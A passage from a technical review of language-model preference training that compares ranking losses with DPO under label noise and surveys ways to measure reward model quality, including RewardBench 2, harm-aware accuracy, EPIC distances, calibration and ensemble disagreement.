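| Mallows-RMJ | Top 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 | – |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top 4 | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 | – |

Training on a choice of the best of five responses, instead of DPO's pair, raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by 7.8 points and the Arena-Hard win rate by 3.0. Both methods use the multinomial logit loss, with DPO as the two-response case, so the main change was that training also used the three middle responses. But the gain disappeared in both stricter comparisons. The two models scored almost the same when length was controlled, and DPO scored slightly higher when GPT-5-mini was the judge.

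Mallows-RMJ shows the effect of length even more clearly. Trained on top-2 rankings, it beat DPO by 12.8 points on plain AlpacaEval but by only 0.7 when length was controlled. The model probably writes longer answers, which the judge scores higher. The version trained on pairs also scored much lower once length was controlled, so rankings are not the only cause of the drop.

Much of Mallows-RMJ's lead over DPO comes from its loss function. When both methods used the same best–worst pairs, Mallows-RMJ scored 8.5 points higher than DPO on plain AlpacaEval and 3.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. Moving from those pairs to top-2 rankings added 4.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on Arena-Hard. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the pairwise version scored highest of all methods, 1.6 points above the top-2 version, although their 95% intervals overlap.

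Tang and Feng also trained Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B with DPO and with top-2 Mallows-RMJ. On Gemma, the top-2 model scored 3.7 points higher than DPO on plain AlpacaEval but 2.4 points lower with length controlled. On Mistral, it led by about 18 points on the plain measure and 6 with length controlled, but the two were level on Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng did not include pairwise Mallows-RMJ in these tests, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the ranking and how much from the loss.

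Top-2 Mallows-RMJ did about as well as fully trained DPO after using roughly 40% of the data. At the reported speeds, training on that much data would take 1.4 hours, compared with 1.5 for the full DPO run. But the same problem applies here, because pairwise Mallows-RMJ might also need less data than DPO.

### The same rankings with different losses

A more direct test keeps the kind of ranking the same and changes only the loss. Tang and Feng trained an all-pairs version of DPO on the same top-2 rankings they used with the multinomial logit loss, splitting them into seven pairs per prompt. The all-pairs model scored 7.1 points lower than the multinomial logit model on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 6.2 points lower on Arena-Hard. On UltraFeedback test prompts, it beat the dataset's preferred responses in 52.0% of comparisons, while the multinomial logit model beat them in 64.0%.

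Noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Both losses used the same labels, and the calculations for lists of four suggest that independent errors weaken the two kinds of training by similar amounts. Training length is a more likely cause, since the all-pairs model trained on seven times as many examples as ordinary DPO did. It also used each prompt's best response four times in one pass through the data, and similar repetition made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

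*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compares the two losses in simulated robot control. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked sets of three, four or five pictures of a robot arm by how close the arm was to completing its task. A reward model learned from these rankings, using either the Plackett–Luce loss or the Bradley–Terry loss on all implied pairs, and a policy then trained on the reward model's scores. Each method made four ranking requests per round of training. The table shows the average success rate over five runs, with the Plackett–Luce result first and the all-pairs result second.

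| Task | Single pairs | Three images | Four images | Five images | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 89% | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% | 86% |
| Close a door | 39% | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% | 100% |
| Press a button | 38% | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% | 88% |

Plackett–Luce did better than all pairs in three of the nine comparisons and worse in six. Its average success rate was 52%, compared with 54% for all pairs. The only difference with a p-value below 0.05 was Plackett–Luce's lead on pressing a button with five images. Correcting for the nine comparisons raised that p-value from 0.045 to 0.405.

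The experiment was too small to detect a modest difference. On the door task, results for the same method ranged from 0% to 100% between runs. With four images, the gap between the losses would have needed to be about 36 points on the drawer task and 51 on the door task to be statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts that when responses are equally good, splitting rankings of four into pairs increases variance by only about 6%, which is too little to detect with five runs.

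*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) in which a Bradley–Terry method that splits rankings into pairs was faster and performed better than Plackett–Luce on the same feedback. So all-pairs training has done much worse in one study, better in another and about the same in a third. Details such as the number of updates and how a batch groups the pairs may matter more than the choice between the two losses.

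### Do longer rankings help?

Tang and Feng conclude that top-2 labels, which name the best and second-best responses, generally work better than labels that name only the best. Their results support this for the Mallows-RMJ loss, which improved on all four of their main measures. Top-2 labels gave the multinomial logit loss no clear benefit, as it did slightly worse on three measures and only 0.2 points better on Arena-Hard.

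Ranking more than the top two responses hardly changed the results. Top-3 rankings did slightly better than top-2 on Arena-Hard and slightly worse on AlpacaEval. Top-4 rankings, which fully order the five responses, scored 2.0 points lower than top-2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 1.9 points lower on AlpacaEval without length control and 0.2 points higher on Arena-Hard.

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The plain AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points, and the Arena-Hard intervals extend about two points either way. These margins are about the size expected from the limited number of test questions and don't appear to include variation between training runs. Even the larger gap on length-controlled AlpacaEval may not reappear if the models are trained again.

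Tang and Feng suggest that very long rankings may help less because the order of the lower places is noisier. This is a conjecture, since they used the same reward model throughout and never varied the noise. Their loss may also be a reason. With a top-4 ranking, it compares each response only with the next one down, whereas with a single-best label it compares the winner with all the others. Longer rankings therefore replace comparisons across wide gaps with comparisons between neighbours, which carry less information about large differences even if every label is correct. Plackett–Luce compares each response with all those ranked below it, so the results may not apply to it.

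The number of responses in a list had a small effect too. For single-best Mallows-RMJ, the plain AlpacaEval score rose from 48.7% with two responses to 50.5% with three and 51.2% with five, while Arena-Hard stayed at about 36%. In lists of three, ranking the second-place response as well as the best one slightly lowered both AlpacaEval scores.

In the robot experiments, performance did not improve steadily with longer rankings either. Over the three tasks, Plackett–Luce averaged 45% with three images, 58% with four and 54% with five, compared with 55% for single pairs. Four rankings of five images imply 40 comparisons, ten times as many as four single pairs, but the longer rankings did not clearly improve the policy. The oracle, presumably trained on the simulator's own reward, did far better on the door and button tasks, so a better reward model could have improved the policies there.

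The choice of images mattered much more in a small test on the drawer task. With one ranking of three images per round, random sampling gave an average success rate of 27% over three runs. Choosing images from different stages of the task raised the rate to 93%. Similar images are hard to rank, and even a correct ranking of them provides little information. This result therefore fits the earlier advice to use longer lists when responses differ clearly in quality.

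In the online version of their training, Wu and colleagues compared pairs with lists of four and varied the radius of their robust loss, where a radius of zero gives the ordinary loss. The table shows how often the reward model rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's, and how often GPT-4 rated them above the dataset's chosen answers.

| Model | Radius | Reward model, pairs | Reward model, lists of four | GPT-4, pairs | GPT-4, lists of four |
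|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.02 | 62.9% | 64.1% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.05 | 56.2% | 61.7% | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 67.2% | 65.6% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 66.0% | 65.2% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 69.5% | 71.9% | 27.7% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, lists of four did no better than pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the finer distinctions a reward model must make in a longer list, and they conclude that the robust loss makes those lists more reliable. Lists of four with the correction gave the best results, but pairs with the best radius came close, so most of the improvement did not require longer lists.

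The remaining lead is tiny. The percentages fit a test set of 256 prompts, in which case the best 8B result for lists would lead the best result for pairs by six prompts according to the reward model and by three according to GPT-4. Choosing the best radius after seeing the results also favours whichever method had a lucky run.

The reward model and GPT-4 gave different estimates of how much training helped. Before online training, GPT-4 preferred the 8B model's answers to the dataset's 24.6% of the time. After training without the correction, that rate had barely changed, although the reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones in about two-thirds of cases. If ties count as successes, GPT-4's rate rose from 42.6% to 43.8% with pairs and 45.9% with lists. Part of the gain in surrogate reward may therefore not be a gain in quality.

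### Adding wrong rankings on purpose

None of these comparisons varied the amount of noise, but Wu and colleagues did in a separate offline experiment with UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each already scored. They added either near-tie or top-rank errors to 40% or 100% of the training rankings, then measured Kendall's tau between the trained model's ranking of new responses and the uncorrupted reference ranking.

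The table compares DPO, the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss and robust Plackett–Luce with a radius of 0.05.

| Model | Loss | Clean | Near-tie, 40% | Near-tie, 100% | Top-rank, 40% | Top-rank, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | DPO | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Plackett–Luce | 0.288 | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Robust Plackett–Luce | 0.276 | 0.274 | 0.262 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
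| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 0.316 | 0.291 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plackett–Luce | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3-8B | Robust Plackett–Luce | 0.347 | 0.356 | 0.327 | 0.329 | 0.146 |

Near-tie errors did little harm. Even when every training ranking contained one, Plackett–Luce lost only about 0.04 at either model size, and DPO lost nearly as much. This agrees with the earlier calculation that swapping two neighbours preserves most of a ranking's signal.

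With top-rank errors in 40% of the rankings, Plackett–Luce lost less than DPO at 0.6B (0.045 versus 0.054) but more at 8B (0.041 versus 0.014). The 8B result is the clearest case in which the errors hurt Plackett–Luce more than DPO. Plackett–Luce still finished ahead at 8B because it had started with a lead of 0.046.

When every ranking had the wrong response in first place, both losses did badly, but DPO lost almost all its ability to rank responses. If the response wrongly placed first is equally likely to be any of the three worse ones, four of the six pairs are still in the right order on average. The average first Plackett–Luce update would then keep 48% of its signal, compared with 17% for an update from only the first and last responses.

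Noise lowered scores less with the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss than with DPO in five of the eight noisy conditions, and more in the other three. At 8B, Plackett–Luce scored higher than DPO in every condition. In tests on the older Qwen2.5 models, it also scored higher for every kind of noise tested.

The robust loss with a radius of 0.05 beat ordinary Plackett–Luce in all eight noisy conditions, though it did slightly worse with clean labels. With a radius of 0.10, it did worse than ordinary Plackett–Luce in seven of the eight noisy conditions.

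Wu and colleagues give no error bars for these results. The accuracies in their tests of different radii are consistent with a test set of 300 prompts for the 0.6B model, which would give each average tau a standard error of about 0.03, larger than many of the differences in the table. The paper also reports two values, 0.284 and 0.261, for the same clean 0.6B setting, robust Plackett–Luce with a radius of 0.10. The collapse under 100% top-rank errors is much too large to be chance, and the robust loss's eight wins over the ordinary loss form a consistent pattern, but most individual gaps are uncertain.

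Single runs may also vary a good deal. On Qwen2.5-7B, top-rank errors in 40% of the rankings cut DPO's tau from 0.333 to 0.138, while Plackett–Luce's fell only from 0.390 to 0.341. DPO's drop was 14 times as large as on Qwen3-8B with the same noise. Near-tie errors seemed to raise DPO's tau on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.365, which is hard to explain except by differences between runs or test sets.

The test also favors Plackett–Luce, because Kendall's tau measures how well a model orders all four responses, while DPO trained on only one pair from each list. Training DPO on all six pairs would show how much of Plackett–Luce's lead at 8B comes from the extra information and how much from the loss. On the pairs in RewardBench, Plackett–Luce's lead with clean labels was only 0.1 points at 0.6B and 1.1 points at 8B.

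### Comparing groups of responses

A developer can also use several responses without ordering all of them. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) label one group of responses as better than another. They designed the method mainly for qualities that no single answer can show, such as variety in a set of stories. The DPO version replaces each response's implicit score with the average implicit score of a group.

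Averaging makes a comparison less dependent on any one response. Suppose a stronger model's answers are one point better on average than a weaker model's, and the quality of each model's answers has a standard deviation of 1. A single answer from the stronger model is better than one from the weaker model 76% of the time, but the average of four is better than the weaker model's average of four 92% of the time. A label that always favours the stronger model is therefore right more often for groups. A poor answer in the preferred group also has less influence, because at the start of training each of the group's four members gets a quarter of the derivative that a response in an ordinary pair would get.

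Wang and colleagues report that group comparisons are more robust than single comparisons, particularly when the dataset has noisy labels. This supports using more responses per label, but it is only indirect evidence about ranking losses, because a group label doesn't rank the responses within each group. Averaging also doesn't help if the group label is wrong, because training then moves the policy towards the worse group.

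### Differences that make the studies hard to combine

The pairs in these studies are not equally reliable. Tang and Feng's DPO trains on the best and worst of five responses, whose order small errors rarely reverse, whereas the robot experiments compare two images drawn at random. With the same reward model, a ranking could therefore look less reliable than the best-and-worst pairs but more reliable than the random ones.

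Pairs and rankings also require different amounts of work for the same number of prompts. In online training, a list of four requires twice as many new responses and scores as a pair, so a fair comparison might give the pairwise method twice as many prompts. Splitting a ranking into pairs creates many more training examples without any new labels. None of the language-model comparisons described here keeps both the number of scored responses and the number of updates the same for both methods.

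The choice of judge can also change the result, as it did with GPT-5-mini on Arena-Hard. One judge in the online experiment was the reward model that had supplied the training labels, so it would also give the policy higher scores for reproducing the errors in those labels.

All the language models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. With clean labels, the ordinary ranking loss had an advantage for Qwen3 at 8B but not at 0.6B. Much larger models might learn more from a ranking or memorize more of its errors, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

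| Study | Source of noise | Was noise varied? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Feng | Errors of one reward model | No | Rankings raised plain win rates, but hardly changed length-controlled scores |
| Wu and colleagues, offline | Rankings corrupted on purpose | Yes | Plackett–Luce and DPO lost similar amounts to near-tie errors; DPO lost more when every first place was wrong |
| Wu and colleagues, online | Errors of one reward model | No | Lists of four matched pairs without the correction and did slightly better with it |
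| *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* | Errors of a vision-language model | No | No reliable difference between Plackett–Luce and all pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Noisy preference labels | Tested on noisy data | Groups were more robust than single responses, but the study did not test full rankings |

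## How can the quality of a reward model be measured?

The usual way to measure a reward model's quality is to count how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. This pairwise accuracy takes little compute to measure, but it only roughly predicts how good a policy trained with the reward model will be. Other tests check which response the reward model ranks first, whether the gaps between its scores are the right size, and what happens when a policy is trained to maximize those scores. Developers who train on rankings also need to know where in a list the mistakes fall.

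### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy needs $N$ test pairs in which people or another trusted source have already picked the better response. With $y_w$ for the better response and $y_l$ for the worse one, it is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > \hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. Guessing gives 50%.

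The formula ignores the size of each gap, so a disastrous mistake counts the same as a trivial one. In the earlier example of over-optimization, a prompt has 100 possible responses. The reward model scores ten good responses and 89 ordinary ones correctly, but it rates one bad response above all the others. It correctly orders 890 of the 989 pairs with different true rewards, an accuracy of 90%. Yet at $\beta = 0.25$, a policy trained on its scores mostly produces the bad response.

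Accuracy also depends on the choice of test pairs. Random errors reverse pairs of responses that are close in quality far more often than pairs that are far apart, so the same reward model can have excellent accuracy on one benchmark and mediocre accuracy on another.

Most benchmarks contain responses from other language models, which may differ from those of the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model can be much less accurate on the policy's responses than on those from other models.

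Overlap between training and test data can also inflate accuracy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) mentions that the company Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from one reward model's training data because they overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, the benchmark that Afsharrad and colleagues used.

### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to be harder than the original and less exposed to such overlap. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers also found no overlap between the prompts and twenty common tests of language models.

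For most prompts, the reward model has to give the one correct response a higher score than three wrong ones. Guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. The prompts cover six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers checked the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tested constraints such as avoiding the letter "u" |
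| Mathematics | 183 | Majority voting, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria and human checks |
| Focus | 495 | They made the wrong responses by altering the prompt, so that they strayed from the original question |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check of questions with several correct answers |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

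Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the paper's table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Tang and Feng used this model to label their rankings.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. An 8-billion-parameter language model generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The researchers graded the responses that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

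That is strong evidence for this use. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The benchmark would probably give less guidance to a developer choosing between a few good reward models.

The results for PPO were less clear. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Low RewardBench 2 scores roughly predicted poor PPO results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on that benchmark produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

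Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of just downloading that reward model.

Best-of-n sampling is also a milder test than PPO. It chooses among responses sampled from the original policy, and with $n = 16$ the KL divergence from that policy is at most $\log 16 - 15/16 = 1.84$. PPO can move the policy much further, to responses that a fixed benchmark doesn't contain.

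### Where reward models stand in 2026

RewardBench 2 was still in use in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* evaluated reward models on it and four other benchmarks. One of those four, PPE Correctness, has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. The prompts come from tasks with checkable answers, so the labels do not depend on a judge's taste.

Newer benchmarks have found weaknesses that the overall RewardBench 2 score does not measure. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models' scores reflect what a particular user wants. They took four responses in different styles and wrote a prompt to suit each one. For example, a formal, terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, while a chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly, and none picked the right response from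 four more than 49.3% of the time.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which one response meets a user's personal criteria and the other deliberately avoids them. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. In the main test, the reward models did not see the user's profile, so they could not learn those criteria directly. They could still do better than chance by judging general quality, because human raters also gave the rejected responses slightly lower marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

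Results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B give an idea of how much the choice of benchmark matters. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests how well judges rank several responses by how closely they follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Measure | Result | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly best of four | 84.1% | About 25% |
| RMGAP | Pairs | 68.0% | 50% |
| RMGAP | Best of four | 46.6% | 25% |
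| Personalized RewardBench | Pairs | 67% to 72% | 50% |
| IF-RewardBench | Kendall's tau | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0 |

If a list has no ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so a tau of 0.21 means about 60% of pairs are in the right order. That is a poor result for a model that labels rankings, although instruction following is only part of what makes a response good.

General language models can also act as judges, and they produce some of the best results. *OSReward* (July 2026), a benchmark for judging whether an AI system has completed a task on a computer, describes 90% accuracy as a common minimum for training. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest, at 89.7%. A different model scored highest on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight regardless of how many there are of each.

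### Equal accuracy, different winners

Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can produce very different labels. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and two reward models each make one mistake.

| Response | True reward | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both models order five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%, and have a Kendall's tau of 0.67. But only model 1 ranks the best response first. Top-1 agreement is the share of lists in which the response the reward model ranks first is truly the best. If each model repeats its mistake on every prompt, top-1 agreement is 100% for model 1 and 0% for model 2.

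*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026), which ranks language models instead of responses, deals with the same problem by using a weighted Kendall's tau, in which mistakes near the top count more. If a pair's weight is the sum of the inverses of its two true ranks, A and B have a weight of $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$, and C and D have a weight of $1/3 + 1/4 \approx 0.58$. The weighted tau is then 0.81 for model 1 and 0.52 for model 2.

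This weighting makes sense for best-of-n sampling or for labels that identify only the best response. It is less suitable for Plackett–Luce training, because swapping the last two responses initially changes the update three times as much as swapping the first two.

In practice, pairwise accuracy and top-1 accuracy are often linked. On RMGAP, the best model trained specifically to give scores ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the right response from four options 49.2% of the time. If the right response is better than three equally good alternatives and each score has an independent Gaussian error, a pairwise accuracy of 70% implies a top-1 accuracy of 47%, close to the measured 49.2%. Pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to top-1 accuracy when errors concentrate at one end of the list.

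Reward models that are equal on both kinds of accuracy can still differ in stability. To measure stability, Zhou and Li rewrote each prompt in two ways and counted how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three versions.

| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked for a ranking | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
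| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked for a ranking | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rate each response | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The first two models are equally accurate, but rewording the prompt changes the second model's ranking far more often. Some of these changes may do little harm, because only one of the four responses suits each prompt and the other three may have no clear order. High stability doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that ignored the prompt would give the same ranking every time.

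### Accuracy that accounts for harm

Earlier results on harmful and benign errors suggest a different correction to accuracy. Policy-gradient training seldom makes a response more common if it scores below the policy's current average, so a mistake between two such responses may not matter. Shang and colleagues built this idea into harm-aware accuracy. For a prompt with one preferred response $y^+$ and several rejected responses $y_k^-$, the reward model passes if

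$$\max_k \hat r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{\hat r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of responses that the policy writes for that prompt. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model passes. Ordinary accuracy leaves out $\bar V(x)$.

Suppose the policy's responses score 2 on average, and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.5 and a rejected one 1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would probably discourage both responses. This is too lenient if the preferred response is excellent, since its low score stops the policy from learning it. In the extreme case, a reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average would get 100% harm-aware accuracy.

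To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and repeated every run three times. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method, on UltraFeedback prompts and took the true reward from a separate reward model, ArmoRM. They estimated each policy's average score from ten responses per prompt.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but neither predicted it well. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the paper's rounded results for three of the language models.

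| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |

With only 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the improvement is uncertain for any one policy. However, it also appeared with other prompts, another true reward and a GPT model as judge. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write, in a further version, did not consistently help.

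A reward model's effect can depend heavily on the policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward raised OLMo-2-1B's true reward by 0.28, the largest increase from any of the 13 reward models. But it lowered Llama-3.2-1B's true reward by 1.95, while every other reward model raised it. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for the two policies, at 85.4% and 85.0%, so the measure did not predict the drop.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, was among the three least helpful reward models for all three policies in the table. Its low ranking may partly reflect disagreement with ArmoRM, whose scores contain errors. Shang and colleagues also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts, using ArmoRM's preferences as labels, and found that it correlated negatively with the training results. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted those results better.

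Accuracy alone is not enough to measure a reward model's quality, partly because it ignores reward variance. A reward model can order responses correctly but give them scores too close together for quick learning. Harm-aware accuracy is less relevant to labelling than to reinforcement learning, because sorting responses does not use the policy's average score. A mistake between two low-scoring responses therefore still produces a wrong label.

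### Comparing whole reward functions

Some measures compare two reward functions directly instead of counting mistakes on chosen pairs. EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), gives a distance between zero and one. The distance can be zero for two reward functions that differ only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another such change is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it again on leaving.

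A language model that earns one reward per response is a simple case, because shaping then only adds a constant to all the responses to a prompt. EPIC removes this constant by subtracting the average reward for each prompt. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

In the example with 100 responses, the scores and true rewards have a correlation of 0.61, which gives a distance of 0.44. Scores that were always ten times the true reward would have a distance of zero.

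If the EPIC distance between two reward functions is small, the best policy for one can lose only a limited amount of reward (its regret) under the other. In the original experiments, the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true reward also predicted how well the resulting policies did, even in new environments.

*STARC* (2023) argues that this guarantee should instead bound the loss relative to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. A loss of 0.1 is serious if that difference is 0.1 and trivial if it is 10. The paper proves that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small relative loss, and that a large EPIC distance does not guarantee a large one. STARC distances also adjust and rescale the rewards before comparing them, but in a way that gives both guarantees for the worst-case relative loss.

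Both measures are hard to apply to language models. They need the true reward function, which nobody has, so a developer would have to use a stronger reward model instead. Prompts also have too many possible responses to compare them all, and a sample may miss a rare response that the reward model overrates and that training later makes common. EPIC's upper bound on regret becomes looser as the policy increasingly favours responses that are rare in the sample.

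EPIC also has a drawback when training includes a KL penalty, because it ignores the scale of the rewards. Halving every score gives a reward function at zero EPIC distance from the original, but has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. Shang and colleagues object that measures like these treat two reward functions as equivalent if they put all policies in the same order, even though training a policy may be much slower with one than with the other.

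### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by its scores match how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. For pairs whose scores differ by one point, that should be 73% of the time. Doubling all the scores would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged but raise the predicted rate for those same pairs to 88%.

To check calibration, a developer can group test pairs by score gap and compare predicted and observed preferences. If people agree with the reward model on only 62% of pairs with a one-point gap, the gaps are too wide. Dividing them by about two would correct this group, since $\sigma(0.49) = 0.62$. If the same factor works for every group, rescaling is enough. If wide gaps remain unreliable after rescaling, the reward model probably has a bias or occasional large errors.

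Calibration matters most to developers who keep the scores, for example as soft labels. It matters less when the scores are only used to sort responses, because rescaling them doesn't change the order. However, a developer who drops pairs with close scores still needs to know how reliable a given score gap is.

A more direct test of gap size is to compare it with human ratings of how much better one response is than the other. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their reward models predict such ratings to within one level about 85% of the time on new data. On a seven-level scale, a model that always predicted a tie would be within one level whenever the human rating was a tie or a slight preference either way, so the figure depends partly on how many ratings are near the middle.

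The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests how far apart a reward model scores equally good answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should give red and green similar scores, both well above brown. The domain score is higher when a model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and when the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Scores of 5.0 for red, 4.2 for green and 1.0 for brown would meet both criteria, because the gap is 3.2 and the spread is 0.8. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.2% on Ties and a smaller model from the same family scored 67.7%, though both scored at least 96% on Focus.

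### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can estimate random error without human labels by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their training samples or starting points. When the models disagree about a response, its score is less certain, so developers can drop the response or ask people to judge it.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models can share a bias. Write the scores of two reward models as $\hat r_1 = r^* + b + e_1$ and $\hat r_2 = r^* + b + e_2$, where $b$ is the bias they have in common. Subtracting one from the other gives

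$$\hat r_1 - \hat r_2 = e_1 - e_2.$$

The bias cancels, so no amount of data about the models' disagreement can reveal it.

Agreement between reward models can make them look more accurate than they are, as the earlier example of length bias shows. A reward model that adds 1.5 points to the longer answer mislabels 35% of pairs, but two such models with independent random errors disagree on only 22%. If the models shared no bias and each mislabeled a fraction $f$ of pairs, they would disagree on a fraction $2f(1-f)$. A developer who assumed this would estimate that each model mislabels only 13% of pairs.

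A stronger bias makes the estimate worse. If both models add 3 points to the longer answer, they mislabel 49% of pairs but disagree on only 2%. The developer would then estimate an error rate of about 1%.

Shared biases are likely because many reward models are built on the same base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied ten models from the RewardBench leaderboard, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. Many developers also train on the same public datasets. Choosing reward models with different base models and training data makes their errors less alike, but a preference that many people share, such as a liking for long answers, can still appear in every dataset.

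Finding a shared bias requires evidence from outside the group, such as results on tasks with checkable answers. A developer can also change only the suspected feature, for example by padding a response without adding content, and measure how much the score rises. In the length example, the score would rise by 1.5 points on average, even though both reward models ranked the same answer higher.

### Optimizing against the reward model

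A more demanding test is to raise the reward model's scores as high as possible and have a stronger judge evaluate the resulting responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-model method does this with PPO, but best-of-n sampling takes less compute because it needs no training. The next table shows the results of best-of-n sampling for the example with 100 responses, assuming the policy is equally likely to write any of them.

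| Responses drawn | Average score of the pick | Average true reward of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 1.92 | −0.85 |

With 16 responses, this reward model looks helpful. Its serious error shows up only in larger samples, which are more likely to include the overrated response. A developer should therefore test several values of $n$ and look for where the judge's rating begins to fall. Malik and colleagues tested only $n = 16$, as did Ma and colleagues.

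Ma and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts results in best-of-n sampling and PPO. They tried six reward models on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model judged the responses by each user's criteria. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models correlated at 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n sampling and at 0.37 with their ranking in PPO.

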